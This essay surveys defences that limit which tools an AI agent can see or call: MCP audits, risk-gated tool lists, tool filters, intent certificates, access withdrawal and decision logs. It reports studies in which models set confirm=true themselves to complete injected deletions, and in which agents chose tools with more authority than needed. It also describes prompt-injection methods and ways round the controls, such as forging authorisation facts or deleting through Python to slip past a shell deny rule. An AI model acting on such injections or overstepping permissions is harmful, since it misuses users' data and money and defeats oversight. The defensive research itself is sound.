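Grading by hand takes time, especially if an agent uses tools from many servers. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents a program that grades MCP servers. Its static analysis searches Python code and tool descriptions for signs of risky capabilities, such as a function that runs shell commands. Its dynamic analysis runs the server in an isolated container, sends it malicious inputs and records the commands, file operations and network connections that follow. The program adds up the capabilities it finds, weighted by severity and confidence, and converts the total into a risk level.

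Huang and colleagues tested nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Static analysis flagged the two written in Python but none of the seven written in JavaScript, which it can't yet analyse. Dynamic analysis flagged all nine. However, five of the JavaScript servers received the same score, 60.7 out of 100, although their flaws ranged from outdated packages to malicious tools. The score may therefore reflect something these servers have in common, such as the software they run on. The researchers tested no harmless servers, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

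They also ran the program on MCPTox, a benchmark of tools with malicious descriptions. The program detected risky capabilities in 367 of 491 samples (74.7%), but rated 92.3% low-risk and the rest medium. A company that let its agents use every tool rated low-risk would admit most of these attacks.

The program checks for technical capabilities, while Iyer and Babu's grades depend on consequences. A payment and a weather forecast may each take one outbound network request, and the code alone may not show which request moves money. An automated audit is more useful for finding a tool that is described as only reading files but also writes them. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends checking for such mismatches before a tool reaches the model, and makes whoever builds the application partly responsible for vetting.

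### Adding up the risk of a call

A risk class applies to every call to a tool, although deleting one temporary file is less serious than deleting a whole folder. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, give each call its own score:

$$R(\text{call}) = w_t \, r(\text{tool}) + w_a \, r(\text{args}) + w_c \, r(\text{context}).$$

The three terms are the risks of the tool, its arguments and the circumstances, each multiplied by a weight. A call needs human approval if its score reaches a threshold $\tau$.

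Unlike the intersection rule, a weighted sum lets harmless-looking arguments offset a dangerous tool. Suppose the weights for the tool, its arguments and the context are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the approval threshold is 0.6. A deletion tool has a risk of 0.9, but the file path and the context look harmless and get 0.2 each. The total is $0.45 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.55$, so the deletion goes ahead without approval.

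Sigdel and Baral replayed sequences of tool calls with inserted faults and unsafe actions, in 225 runs at five levels of strictness. The strictest level blocked 68.1% of the unsafe calls, but only 6.7% of tasks succeeded, compared with 35.6% without any enforcement. The strictest level added risk-based approvals and the removal of secrets from outputs to the controls of a less strict level that blocked 59.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Its 45 runs averaged 0.022 approvals per task, which corresponds to one approval in total. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence on whether the additive score works.

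### How Risk-Aware Causal Gating works

RACG builds on causal filtering, an earlier method by the same two researchers that shows an agent only the next tool on a path to its goal. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) describes each tool by the facts it needs and the facts it produces. For example, to move a dentist appointment, an agent needs the event's identifier, which only `search_events` supplies, so the agent sees `search_events` first and `update_event` afterwards.

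In a test with four models and 102 tasks, the success rate rose from 83% with all 100 tools visible to 99% with causal filtering. Claude 3.5 Haiku improved from 48% to 94%, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task either way. Long tool lists can therefore confuse a model, as AWS warns, but a more capable model may handle them.

Causal filtering ignores risk, so it will show a deletion tool if that is the shortest way to the goal. RACG adds a risk class and authorisation variables to each tool's description, which Iyer and Babu call a contract:

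$$t = (d, R, E, c, \rho, \alpha).$$

Here $d$ is the description in words, $R$ the set of preconditions, $E$ the set of effects, $c$ the cost, $\rho$ the risk class and $\alpha$ the set of authorisation variables. For `send_email`, the effect is `email_sent`, the risk class is high and the authorisation variable is `recipient_confirmed`. The state $s$ is the set of facts established so far. After each call, the system adds the tool's effects to $s$.

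At each step, RACG builds the list as follows:

1. It finds the path from the current state to the goal with the lowest score, which combines length and risk.
2. It takes the first tool on that path, or several if equally good paths begin differently.
3. It shows a low-risk tool immediately. It shows a medium- or high-risk tool only if the state contains all of that tool's authorisation variables.
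4. If this leaves no tool, it looks for a trusted tool that can establish a missing variable, such as `confirm_recipient`, and shows the one with the lowest risk.
5. If no trusted tool can do this, it withholds the risky tool and asks for help from the user or another outside source.

With $F$ for the tools from step 2, the gate in step 3 is

$$V = \{\, t \in F : \rho_t = \text{low} \ \text{ or } \ \alpha_t \subseteq s \,\}.$$

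Suppose a user asks the agent to write and send a reply to Dana's email about the budget. The agent calls `search_emails`, `read_email`, `create_draft` and `send_email`, in that order. While the agent reads Dana's message, `send_email` is not available, so an instruction hidden in the message can't trigger it at that point.

The host software has to run this check and refuse calls to tools that aren't currently on the list, and Iyer and Babu assume that it does.

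Babu and Iyer's earlier benchmark doesn't measure how much such frequent changes to the tool list reduce prompt caching, because the model receives the current state at each step and doesn't need the full conversation history.

### How large the risk penalty has to be

RACG scores a path $\pi$ by adding the cost of its steps to a penalty for their risk:

$$\text{score}(\pi) = \sum_{t \in \pi} c_t + \lambda \sum_{t \in \pi} \text{risk}(\rho_t).$$

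The penalties are 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for medium and 4 for high. Iyer and Babu chose 4 so that one high-risk step would carry a larger penalty than two medium-risk steps combined. The operator sets the weight $\lambda$, which determines how many extra steps the system will take to avoid risk.

Suppose every step costs 1. A safe path has $L_s$ steps, all low-risk, and a risky path has $L_r$ steps, one of them high-risk and the others low-risk. Their scores are $L_s$ and $L_r + 4\lambda$, so the safe path has the lower score if

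$$L_s < L_r + 4\lambda, \quad \text{or} \quad \lambda > \frac{L_s - L_r}{4}.$$

The benchmark limits a task to six steps, so the largest possible difference in length is between a safe path of six steps and a risky path of one. The threshold for the weight is therefore $5/4 = 1.25$. At exactly 1.25, both paths score 6, and RACG chooses the safe path only if it breaks ties that way. At Iyer and Babu's default weight of 2, the risky path scores 9 and the safe path scores 6.

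This calculation assumes that the safe path has no medium-risk steps. If it has $m$ of them, the condition becomes

$$(4 - m)\lambda > L_s - L_r.$$

If the six-step path has two medium-risk steps, $\lambda$ must exceed 2.5, so the default of 2 is too low. If it has four, no value of $\lambda$ is high enough. An operator whose safe paths involve many changes to users' data would therefore need a larger penalty for high-risk tools.

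### The RiskGate benchmark

Iyer and Babu tested RACG on RiskGate, a benchmark with simulated email, calendar and file tools. It contains the 102 tasks from their earlier work and 80 new ones in which a high-risk tool looks useful before anyone has authorised it. The new tasks fall into four groups of 20:

- emails that the agent must send after authorisation
- emails that it only has to read or summarise
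- files that it only has to read or summarise
- calendar tasks with a risky shortcut

The attacks were malicious instructions inserted into the tools' results in each of the 80 new tasks. Each task had three versions of the attack, phrased as a direct command, a role-play and an encoded message, which made 240 attacked runs per method.

The main experiment used a simple program instead of a language model. It obeyed every injected instruction for which the required tool was visible, so it represents the worst case.

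| Method | Tasks completed | Medium- and high-risk tools visible per step | Unauthorised exposures per task | Attack success rate | Authorisation tasks blocked in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 100% | 26.00 | 76.16 | 100% | 0% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 100% | 2.66 | 5.51 | 100% | 0% |
| All tools whose preconditions hold | 100% | 1.51 | 3.11 | 75% | 0% |
| Causal filtering | 100% | 0.20 | 0.11 | 25% | 0% |
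| RACG, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 89% | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0% | 50% |
| RACG, $\lambda = 2$ | 100% | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0% | 0% |

Causal filtering alone reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 25%. The remaining successes came from the 20 calendar tasks with a risky shortcut, where the shortest path used an unauthorised tool. RACG's advantage over the earlier method therefore depends on a quarter of the attacked tasks.

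With a penalty weight of $\lambda = 0.5$, RACG chose the risky shortcut, the gate withheld the tool and the task failed. The results are consistent with failure on all 20 calendar tasks, which are half of the 40 tasks that require authorisation and 11% of all 182 tasks. At $\lambda = 1$ and above, RACG took the longer path and completed every task. The attack success rate was zero at every weight tested, because the gate withholds unauthorised tools whichever path scores best.

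Iyer and Babu then had seven hosted models choose the calls: Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-OSS 120B, Nova Premier, Nova Pro and Nova 2 Lite. Every model made the attacker's call in 25% of runs with causal filtering and in none with RACG. All seven completed every task that required an authorised high-risk action. RACG used about 17% more tokens on average, partly because the agent sometimes needed an extra step to get authorisation.

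The identical results probably reflect the design of the test. Causal filtering usually shows the model one tool at a time, and the test forced the model to call a tool wherever its interface supported this. When forced to call a tool, a model that sees only a dangerous one can't refuse to use it. Yao and colleagues gave five inexpensive models more freedom in a test with a deletion tool that required no confirmation. One model never attempted the injected deletion, while another attempted it in all 80 runs. Every attempt succeeded, so the tool's availability matters for some models.

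Iyer and Babu designed both the method and the benchmark, including the tasks, risk classes and attacks. They acknowledge that the 25% figure follows from the number of shortcut tasks they included, and they have not yet tested RACG on an independent benchmark such as AgentDojo.

### Why the guarantee depends on who can authorise a tool

The gate only checks whether a variable such as `payment_confirmed` is in the state, not how it got there. An attacker who can add the variable can therefore open the gate without a real confirmation.

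Iyer and Babu therefore divide facts into trusted and untrusted ones. With $X_T$ for the trusted facts, every authorisation variable must satisfy

$$\bigcup_i \alpha_i \subseteq X_T,$$

and only a trusted tool, such as one that asks the user for confirmation, may establish a trusted fact. A tool that copies or summarises outside content must never do so. Otherwise, an email that claims "the user has confirmed this payment" could become an authorisation when the agent processes it.

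In another 240 runs without this rule, the injected text could set the variable. RACG's attack success rate rose from zero to 25%, the same as for causal filtering. It didn't rise further because RACG still showed only tools on the path to the goal.

The language model shouldn't be able to set authorisation variables either. In another part of their experiment, Yao and colleagues used a deletion tool that ran only with the argument `confirm=true`. The injected text asked for a deletion but didn't mention the argument. Models still set it themselves and completed the deletion in 127 of 169 attempts.

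A company can't expect existing software to provide a trusted confirmation step. Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools in the official MCP registry have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). Of the 41 open-source applications and development kits they examined, 32 had no approval step by default.

### Should reading an email confirm its recipient?

RiskGate lists `confirm_recipient` and `read_email` as the two tools that can establish `recipient_confirmed`. `read_email` is a strange choice, because an attacker can control what an email contains. Iyer and Babu explain that the tool sets the variable from verified metadata or an explicit user action, not from the text of the message.

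Metadata can at best establish which address a message came from. If an attacker pretending to be Dana writes from a similar-looking account, the tool might correctly verify that address and allow a reply to it.

Reading a message also doesn't establish whether the user wants to send one. In the reply to Dana, the user has asked for an email, and the agent needs her address. The host software could reasonably confirm the recipient by comparing the sender's address with Dana's entry in the user's contacts. The authorisation would then come from the user's request and the contact list, and the message would only supply the address to compare.

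RiskGate also has a task in which the agent should only summarise Dana's email. Iyer and Babu say that `send_email` is never authorised there, although the agent has to call `read_email` to write the summary. If that call sets `recipient_confirmed` as it does in the reply task, the gate would no longer withhold `send_email`. Only causal filtering would then keep the tool hidden, because sending an email isn't on the path to a summary.

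Some of the other authorisation rules are even harder to justify. `read_email` and `read_file` can establish `deletion_approved`, although people read many things they want to keep. For `update_event`, the authorisation variable is the event's identifier, which `search_events` supplies. The identifier specifies which event to change but doesn't show that the user agreed to it being changed.

*HASTE* (2026) includes a similar rule that at first shows only tools for inspecting the system, then unlocks the rest after any attempt at inspection, even a failed one. This may encourage an agent to inspect the system before acting, but it doesn't establish that anyone has authorised the action. `confirm_recipient` would be a better source of authorisation for sending an email if it showed the user the address and waited for an answer.

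### What can still go wrong after the gate opens

The variable `recipient_confirmed` doesn't record which recipient the user confirmed. While replying to Dana, the agent may read an injected instruction at the second step and still have it in context at the fourth, when `send_email` becomes available. It could then send the reply to the attacker.

Preventing this requires a check on the call's arguments. *ToolFence* (2026) labels each argument as coming from the user, a tool's output or the model, and refuses a call that would change something if its authorisation is uncertain. However, a language model makes this decision and can also make mistakes.

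An authorisation can also outlast its purpose. RACG never removes entries from its state, so once a user has confirmed a payment, `payment_confirmed` remains for the rest of the task and the gate is already open for any second payment. Zhu and colleagues tie each approval to a fingerprint of the tool, its arguments and the expected impact. When a policy requires this check, the server refuses the call unless the fingerprint still matches, so approval to pay a supplier €50 doesn't cover a payment of €500. An optional extension also refuses the call if the relevant record has changed since the approval.

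A high-risk tool wrongly classed as low-risk can run without authorisation. Yao and colleagues calculate that destructive calls would still run without approval in 5.4% of pairings even if every application asked for approval before using any tool not marked safe. The tools in these pairings have no confirmation step of their own and are annotated as read-only or non-destructive.

Even a correct risk class describes a tool only on its own. `search_emails` is low-risk by itself, but Model Context Protocol points out that its risk depends on the other tools in the session, such as one that can send the search results to an outsider.

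## Controlled experiments: fitting the tool list to the user's request

A bookkeeper's role may cover reading, creating, deleting and exporting expense records, because the job sometimes involves all four. When the bookkeeper asks an agent to show this month's records and point out anything unusual, the agent only needs to read. The role check doesn't depend on the request, so the tools for deleting and exporting stay on the list. If the company runs all four tools itself in its own country, the trust-domain and jurisdiction checks won't remove them either. A risk gate would withhold the most dangerous tools until somebody authorised them, but it requires a description of every tool's preconditions and effects.

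Surplus tools can cause trouble even without an attacker, because agents don't reliably choose the least powerful tool that would do the job. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a study of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more authority than the task required in more than 30% of cases. Fitting the tool list to the request removes this choice, but it is difficult to work out which tools the request needs.

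### AgentDojo's tool filter

One solution is to ask the model which tools the request needs. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the benchmark that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao later used for AgentCap. The benchmark combines 97 user tasks with 27 attackers' goals to make 629 attacked cases in four simulated settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts to see whether the attacker's goal was met, because a language model acting as judge might itself be misled by the injection.

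The tool filter first gives the model the user's request and the full tool list, and the model names the tools it needs. The agent then starts work with only those tools. Because the model chooses before it reads any email, file or web page, instructions hidden there can't affect the choice.

In the 2024 test with GPT-4o, the filter lowered the attack success rate from 47.7% with no defense to 7.5%. It worked well because many of the users' tasks only required reading, while the attacks required writing or sending.

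It can't help when the user's task and the attack need the same tools. Let $N(u)$ be the tools that user task $u$ needs and $M(a)$ the tools that attack $a$ needs. Even a filter that always selects exactly $N(u)$ leaves the attack possible if

$$M(a) \subseteq N(u).$$

Debenedetti and colleagues found that in 17% of their test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack. For example, a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and an attacker injects an instruction to send the money to a different account. The agent needs the payment tool for both.

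*ToolFence* reports a lower count for the same benchmark, 85 of 629 cases (13.5%), but sets aside another 20 as ambiguous. Most of these are attacks in the travel setting that require no tool call, so their $M(a)$ is empty and therefore a subset of every $N(u)$. Including all 20 gives 105 cases (16.7%), so the two counts may differ only in how they treat this group.

The 85 cases are unevenly distributed:

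| Setting | Attacked cases | Cases in which the task's own tools suffice for the attack | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 240 | 18 | 7.5% |
| Slack | 105 | 19 | 18.1% |
| Travel | 140 | 6 | 4.3% |
| Banking | 144 | 42 | 29.2% |

In this benchmark, then, a perfect filter would leave the most openings in banking, where a successful attack can cost the user money.

Debenedetti and colleagues describe other limits. Sometimes the agent can't know which tools it needs until it has seen the result of an earlier call. If a user gives the agent several tasks in one conversation, an attacker can inject an instruction to wait until a later task makes the right tool available. Some attacks need no extra tool, such as an instruction in a hotel listing to recommend that hotel.

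### The filter on other models

In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026), who works at the security company Silverfort, re-scored AgentDojo's published logs for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. He re-scored 76 of the 97 tasks and used the other 21 to develop his own defence.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed without an attack |
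|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 67.1% |
| Marking outside text with delimiters | 40.2% | 69.7% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool call | 25.4% | 82.9% |
| Stopping the agent when a classifier detects an injection | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| Tool filter | 6.5% | 69.7% |

The 95% confidence interval for the tool filter's attack success rate runs from 4.0% to 9.3%, which includes the 2024 figure. Because the logs are from the same model family and the same benchmark, this is a more careful analysis of old evidence and provides little information about newer agents. The interval for the completion rate with the filter is wide, from 59.2% to 80.3%, so a moderate loss of completed tasks remains possible.

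*ToolFence* reports just such a loss on four other models:

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, tool filter | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, tool filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max | 21.2% | 1.5% | 66.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 2.1% | 59.8% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 22.3% | 2.5% | 74.5% | 54.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.4% | 3.5% | 52.3% | 36.4% |

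These attack rates are averages over six phrasings of the injection, so they aren't directly comparable with Shavit's 6.5%. The completion rates are harder to reconcile, because the filter lowered them by 16 to 20 percentage points for these models but did not measurably lower GPT-4o's.

The models may be worse at predicting which tools they will need. The filter also differed slightly from AgentDojo's version, which keeps the selection step in the conversation. The software that served the models rejected this format, so the ToolFence team started a fresh conversation with the request and the chosen tools, and didn't test how much this change mattered. They were also comparing the filter with their own system, which gave them less reason to tune it. A company that wants to use such a filter should measure completed tasks with its own model, because the published results don't settle how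 much the filter reduces task completion.

Shavit also tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on ten tasks with two attacks each. The injected text reached the agent in all 20 runs, and the agent never followed it, even without a defence. With only 20 runs, the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as about 14%. Undefended GPT-5.4 followed many injections in the AgentCap test, so newer models are not always resistant.

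### Which tools can stay on every list

Shavit's own defence also begins with a model writing a list of tools based on the user's request. The model sees the request, the agent's standing instructions and the catalogue of tools, but nothing that the agent has read. Ordinary code then checks each call against the list. The lists average 4.1 tools, drawn from catalogues of 11 to 28.

Tool lists fitted to the user's request are sometimes too short. In about 15% of the runs without an attack, the agent used a tool that was not on the list. Enforcing the list would have blocked a call in 16.2% of harmless tasks, and 9.6% of attacks would still have reached their harmful step.

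Shavit recovered part of this loss by always allowing tools that only read the user's own data, such as emails, calendars and files. He put 44 of the benchmark's 69 tools in this group. The share of harmless tasks with a blocked call fell from 16.2% to 8.8%, and the share of attacks that reached their harmful step didn't change. An injection may make the agent search the user's mail, but the attacker gains nothing until the agent sends or changes something.

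Fetching a web page needs more caution, because the agent can put private data in the address it requests. In a stricter version of the defence, which also checked arguments and the order of calls, allowing web fetches without a check raised attack success from 2.0% to 5.8%. A tool marked "read-only" may still send data out, so an administrator who wants to leave low-risk tools on every list has to check them for this.

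These results measure only whether the attacker achieved their goal. If an agent needlessly reads an employee's leave record, the record still goes to the model's provider, which may matter for the jurisdiction check even if no attacker is involved.

The figures for Shavit's defence also come from replaying old logs. The replay assumes that an agent gives up on an attack after one blocked call, which may overstate the defence's safety. It also counts a harmless task as failed after a blocked call, although a live agent might have found another way to finish it.

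### Intent certificates

A list of tool names can't show that the bookkeeper wants only this month's records. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) propose a more detailed record of the request, which they call an intent certificate. They add it to OpenPort, the gateway design that ties each approval to a fingerprint of the call. OpenPort's existing rules, such as the permissions in the agent's credential, form the static policy, which doesn't change between requests.

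For the bookkeeper's request, the certificate would allow reading and summarising, limit the resources to this month's records, and rule out exports and changes. It would also contain a confidence score, an expiry time, and a fingerprint of the request so that nobody can use the certificate for a different request. The gateway derives all this from the authenticated user's message. An attachment containing the instruction "export all records" can influence the model's plan, but the gateway doesn't use it to create the certificate.

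The gateway applies the static policy first and then removes the tools that the certificate doesn't justify, so the certificate can narrow the static policy but never widen it. When the agent proposes a call, the gateway tests four conditions:

$$K(t) \subseteq I^{+}, \qquad K(t) \cap I^{-} = \varnothing, \qquad B_R(x) = 1, \qquad B_E(\hat{e}) = 1.$$

Here $K(t)$ is the set of action types that tool $t$ performs, and $I^{+}$ and $I^{-}$ are the sets of types the certificate allows and forbids. $B_R(x)$ is 1 if the call's arguments $x$ stay within the named resources, and $B_E(\hat{e})$ is 1 if its estimated effect $\hat{e}$ stays within the permitted effects. If the bookkeeper asks for a new entry of €23.50, a call that enters €2,350 uses the right tool but fails the last condition.

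Some requests need more than one certificate. For example, a user might ask the agent to find duplicate records, show them and delete the one the user picks. The first certificate covers only finding and showing the duplicates. The gateway issues another for the deletion after the user chooses a record, so if the agent reads something malicious during the search, it has no deletion tool yet.

Even a wrong certificate cannot widen access beyond the static policy, which still applies. But it can allow more than the user asked for. If the software misreads the bookkeeper's request as an export request, the export tool appears on the list because the role permits it.

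### What the certificate trials measured

Zhu and Wang both list the company Accentrust as an affiliation, alongside their universities. They wrote the test tasks and decided what a correct certificate for each would contain.

The first test used 176 synthetic tasks and no language model. Correct certificates shortened the tool lists by 76% on average. Under the static policy alone, all 74 attacks and ambiguous requests either left an unjustified high-risk tool on the list or led the gateway to accept an unsafe action, at least as a draft. With the certificates, none did. No unsafe action was completed in either case, because OpenPort holds risky changes as drafts for a person to review, so the benefit of the certificates was shorter tool lists and fewer unsafe drafts to review.

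Zhu and Wang then had three open-weight models write the certificates and plan the calls. Each model attempted 34 tasks three times. Of the 306 trials, 198 involved an attack or an ambiguous request. The gateway completed no unsafe action in any of these 198 trials but accepted 40 unsafe drafts. The rate of unsafe drafts was 9.1% for Llama 3.3 70B, 24.2% for GPT-OSS 120B and 27.3% for Qwen3-Next 80B. In 24 of the 40 drafts, the call exceeded the amount or other limits in the request. The other 16 followed a deceptive tool description. A person must still approve each draft, but a busy reviewer might approve an unsafe one.

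The absence of completed unsafe actions is weak evidence, because none of the 108 harmless trials finished without review either, so the system had few opportunities to complete an attack. The agent produced a draft in 36 of the harmless trials, made a malformed call in 67, and ended the other five with a question to the user or an unrecognised action.

Zhu and Wang also re-scored the recorded trials under a stricter rule, which converts the certificate's limits to a standard format and refuses calls that don't demonstrably fit them. The rule eliminated all 40 unsafe drafts but also cut the number of useful drafts from 36 to 15. They designed it after seeing the failures in these trials and ran no new ones, so it may well do worse on new tasks.

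In another test with 55 requests, the models identified the correct action types for 73% to 85% of requests, but the correct resources for only 18% to 58%. This favours listing checks, which require identifying that the bookkeeper wants to read records, but not which ones.

Shortening the tool list was far from enough to prevent unsafe proposals. In a test with 54 attacks per model, it lowered their share from 50% to 44% for GPT-OSS, from 89% to 59% for Llama and from 93% to 70% for Qwen. The gateway's call check stopped all the remaining unsafe proposals, which used tools still on the list.

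### Can an agent ask for a tool it can't see?

A short tool list causes a problem when, partway through a task, the agent needs a tool that isn't on it. *ToolFence* gives the example of a user who asks the agent to reply to an email and attach a particular file. The agent may have to search a cloud drive and compare several files to find the right one. If the drive tools aren't on its list, the agent has no indication that they exist and no reason to request them, so it might tell the user that the file is missing.

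Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, answers this objection by separating the option to request access from the access itself. His system for coding agents, PORTICO, starts from a written contract for each task. The contract states what the agent may use from the start, what it may request and under which conditions, which events end that access, and what remains forbidden throughout. At step $t$, the planner's interface is

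$$I_t = \text{Exec}(V_t) \uplus \text{Prop}(F_t) \uplus \text{Req}(Q_t),$$

where $V_t$ is what the agent can use now, $F_t$ the actions it can propose, and $Q_t$ the access it can request. The symbol $\uplus$ means that the three parts stay separate, so an entry in $Q_t$ doesn't give the agent any power to act.

In his main example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to one file of a program and carry the change over to a second file:

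1. The agent starts with the first file, its test and the command that runs the test. It can request access to the second file.
2. It tries to read some packaging notes. PORTICO refuses, because the contract doesn't allow them at any stage.
3. It requests the second file. The contract permits this, so PORTICO issues temporary handles, references that the agent must use to read or change the file.
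4. The agent makes the change and the tests pass. PORTICO withdraws the handles.
5. The agent tries to use an old handle. PORTICO refuses.

The last step, withdrawing access, addresses the same weakness that arises when a payment confirmation stays valid for the rest of a task. Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that grants the same access at the same moments but never withdraws it. Both versions completed the same tasks. Afterwards, PORTICO rejected all ten attempts to reuse old access, while the other version permitted all ten. In a separate file-writing test, PORTICO blocked all six forbidden changes, and the other version allowed all six.

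These clean results are unsurprising because the systems differ only in whether they withdraw access. They show that withdrawal works, but not how often a real agent would try to reuse old access.

In a more direct test of list length, Santos-Grueiro showed the planner every action it could propose while leaving the execution rules unchanged. No forbidden action was executed, but the number of blocked proposals rose from 67 to 84. Hiding actions therefore seems to reduce wasted attempts even when a check at call time would block them, though this comparison covered only four episodes.

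PORTICO answers the objection only for access that the contract's author foresaw. If the contract doesn't list the cloud drive as something the agent may request, PORTICO doesn't help. ToolFence handles unforeseen needs by having a separate reviewer, usually another language model, decide whether the missing permission serves the user's request. Removing this option in a test with Llama 3.3 70B reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8% and barely changed attack success (5.1% to 4.8%). The researchers acknowledge that the reviewer can approve overly broad permissions, especially when an attacker spreads instructions over several records so that a harmful step looks necessary.

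A company can combine the two approaches by replacing the provider's description that the agent sees with a short one of its own, such as "search the cloud drive (on request)".

### Role, trust-domain and jurisdiction filters

None of these experiments varied the user's role, the organisation behind a tool or the country where the tool processes data, so their results apply only partly to filters based on these factors.

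A role normally includes the tools for every task its holder may give the agent, so $N(u) \subseteq S_{\text{role}}$. Any attack that needs only the tools in $N(u)$ is therefore also possible with those in $S_{\text{role}}$. On AgentDojo, a role filter that let users complete all their tasks would leave at least the same 17% of cases open to attack, and probably many more. The attack rates of 6.5% or less shouldn't be read as estimates for a role filter.

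A filter based on the user's request can't replace the role check. Shavit simulated sessions in which another person took over partway through and gave the agent new tasks. His defence did no better than chance at detecting the takeover, because it built each tool list from the new person's requests. An intruder who asks for an export gets a list that includes the export tool, unless the role check removes it first.

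The protection from a trust-domain filter depends partly on whether a model reads untrusted tool descriptions before they are removed. AgentDojo's filter gives the selecting model the whole catalogue, including any malicious descriptions. This may be one reason it did worse on the poisoned descriptions in MCPTox, where 10.1% of attacks on Qwen3-max still succeeded, compared with 1.5% on AgentDojo. A policy engine that checks only who operates each tool can remove an untrusted provider's tools before any model reads their descriptions. It should therefore run before the model selects tools, as the static policy does in Zhu and Wang's design.

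Attack success rates are least useful for evaluating jurisdiction filters. If a company replaces a summariser in Virginia with an identical one in Frankfurt, an attacker can misuse it just as easily, so the rate stays the same. The filter has still worked if the employee's data remain in the EU. A suitable test would offer the agent equivalent tools in different countries, then count how often personal data reach a recipient that the policy excludes and how many tasks fail because no permitted tool can do the work.

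## Tests of decision records: what logging each match result adds

To count the tasks that fail because no permitted tool can do the work, a company has to know which tools the policy engine withheld. A call log doesn't contain this information. In the HR example, the agent calls `search_policies`, `read_leave_record` and `summarise_eu`, and the log records the time, arguments and result of each call. The other five tools don't appear in it.

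A decision record stores how the engine arrived at the tool list. It names the tools the engine considered, the result of each check on each tool, the version of the policy and the attributes the engine used. A record for the HR request might begin like this:

```
record:          list-0412, 7 October 2026, 10:14
user and role:   officer-17, HR officer
agent:           hr-assistant
policy version:  hr-tools v14
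limits:          risk class up to medium; company or contracted
                 vendor; processing in the EU

tool:            summarise_us
attributes:      medium risk; contracted vendor; processing in the
                 US (source: contract, checked 1 September 2026)
risk: pass       role: pass    trust domain: pass    jurisdiction: fail
outcome:         not listed

tool:            update_salary
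attributes:      high risk; company; processing in the EU
risk: fail       role: fail    trust domain: pass    jurisdiction: pass
outcome:         not listed
```

The other six tools follow in the same form.

If the officer later asks why the agent didn't use the American summariser, the call log doesn't show whether policy excluded the tool or the agent made a mistake. The decision record shows that the tool failed only the jurisdiction check, and why. Recording the attributes matters because they change. If the vendor has since moved the summariser to Frankfurt, an auditor who consulted only the current list of tools would think the engine had made an error.

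### 32 results or 22

The engine produces 32 match results for the eight tools if it runs every check, and 22 if it follows the order below and stops at each tool's first failure.

| Check | Results in full record | Failures | Results when stopping early | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 8 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Role | 8 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Trust domain | 8 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Jurisdiction | 8 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
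| Total | 32 | 7 | 22 | 5 |

The shorter record lacks eight passes and two failures. Both failures are role failures, for `update_salary` and `send_payment`.

If the company considers raising the risk cap to high, the full record shows that the officer would gain only `export_records`. The shorter record leaves $2^3 = 8$ possibilities, because the officer might gain any combination of the three tools that failed the risk check. An administrator with only the shorter record might reject a reasonable change for fear that it would let officers make payments.

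Relaxing one check can add only the tools that fail that check and no other. In the full record, `summarise_us`, `public_translator` and `export_records` have one failure each. In the shorter record, all five withheld tools have one failure each, because the engine stopped checking each tool at its first failure.

The engine doesn't have to run all 32 evaluations while the officer waits. If the record contains every tool's attributes and the company keeps its old policy versions, other software can work out the ten missing results later. But the record must then include attributes that the engine never needed, such as where `public_translator` processes data. If the record also stores the results, an auditor can recompute them and look for differences, which would point to a fault in the engine or a change to the record.

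Operators can use a log-only trial to answer similar questions about requests that arrive after it begins, but they need a full record to answer them for past requests. Neither can show what the agent would have done with an extra tool.

### When no rule applies

A check can also end without a pass or a failure because no rule covers the tool, and a record needs a separate value for this result. Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's agent for operating cloud systems, is an example. Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* describes rules that administrators write to deny a tool, allow it or ask for approval. Each rule matches the tool's name and, for tools that run commands, can also match the command. The software looks for a matching deny rule first, then an allow rule, then an ask rule. If it finds none, the tool runs unless another setting requires approval, whereas a default-deny system would block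 it.

One of the sample rules denies `bash(az * delete *)`, which matches commands that delete Azure resources. In these rules, `bash` covers every tool that runs shell, Azure or Kubernetes commands, but not the tool that runs Python. If the agent used a Python script to delete the same resource, the rule wouldn't match and the script could run. Logging "pass" because no deny rule matched would suggest that an administrator had approved the script, while logging "no applicable rule" would show that no rule covered it.

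According to Microsoft's table of scenarios, a tool can run without a person's approval in five ways:

- A hook allows it. Hooks are scripts or language models that administrators add to judge calls in context.
- An allow rule matches.
- An ask rule matches, but the agent is in Autonomous mode, which approves the call automatically.
- No rule matches and the tool normally requires approval, but Autonomous mode again approves the call.
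- No rule matches and nothing requires approval.

A call log could contain the same entry for all five cases. Microsoft promises an audit entry when a hook overrides the rules, even a deny rule, but describes no such entry for tools that run because no rule matched.

Under default deny, a failed match and a missing rule both keep a tool off the list, but they still need different responses. A failure usually reflects somebody's decision, while a missing rule may mean that nobody has looked at the tool. If the record lists both as "fail", administrators can't easily find the tools they still have to grade.

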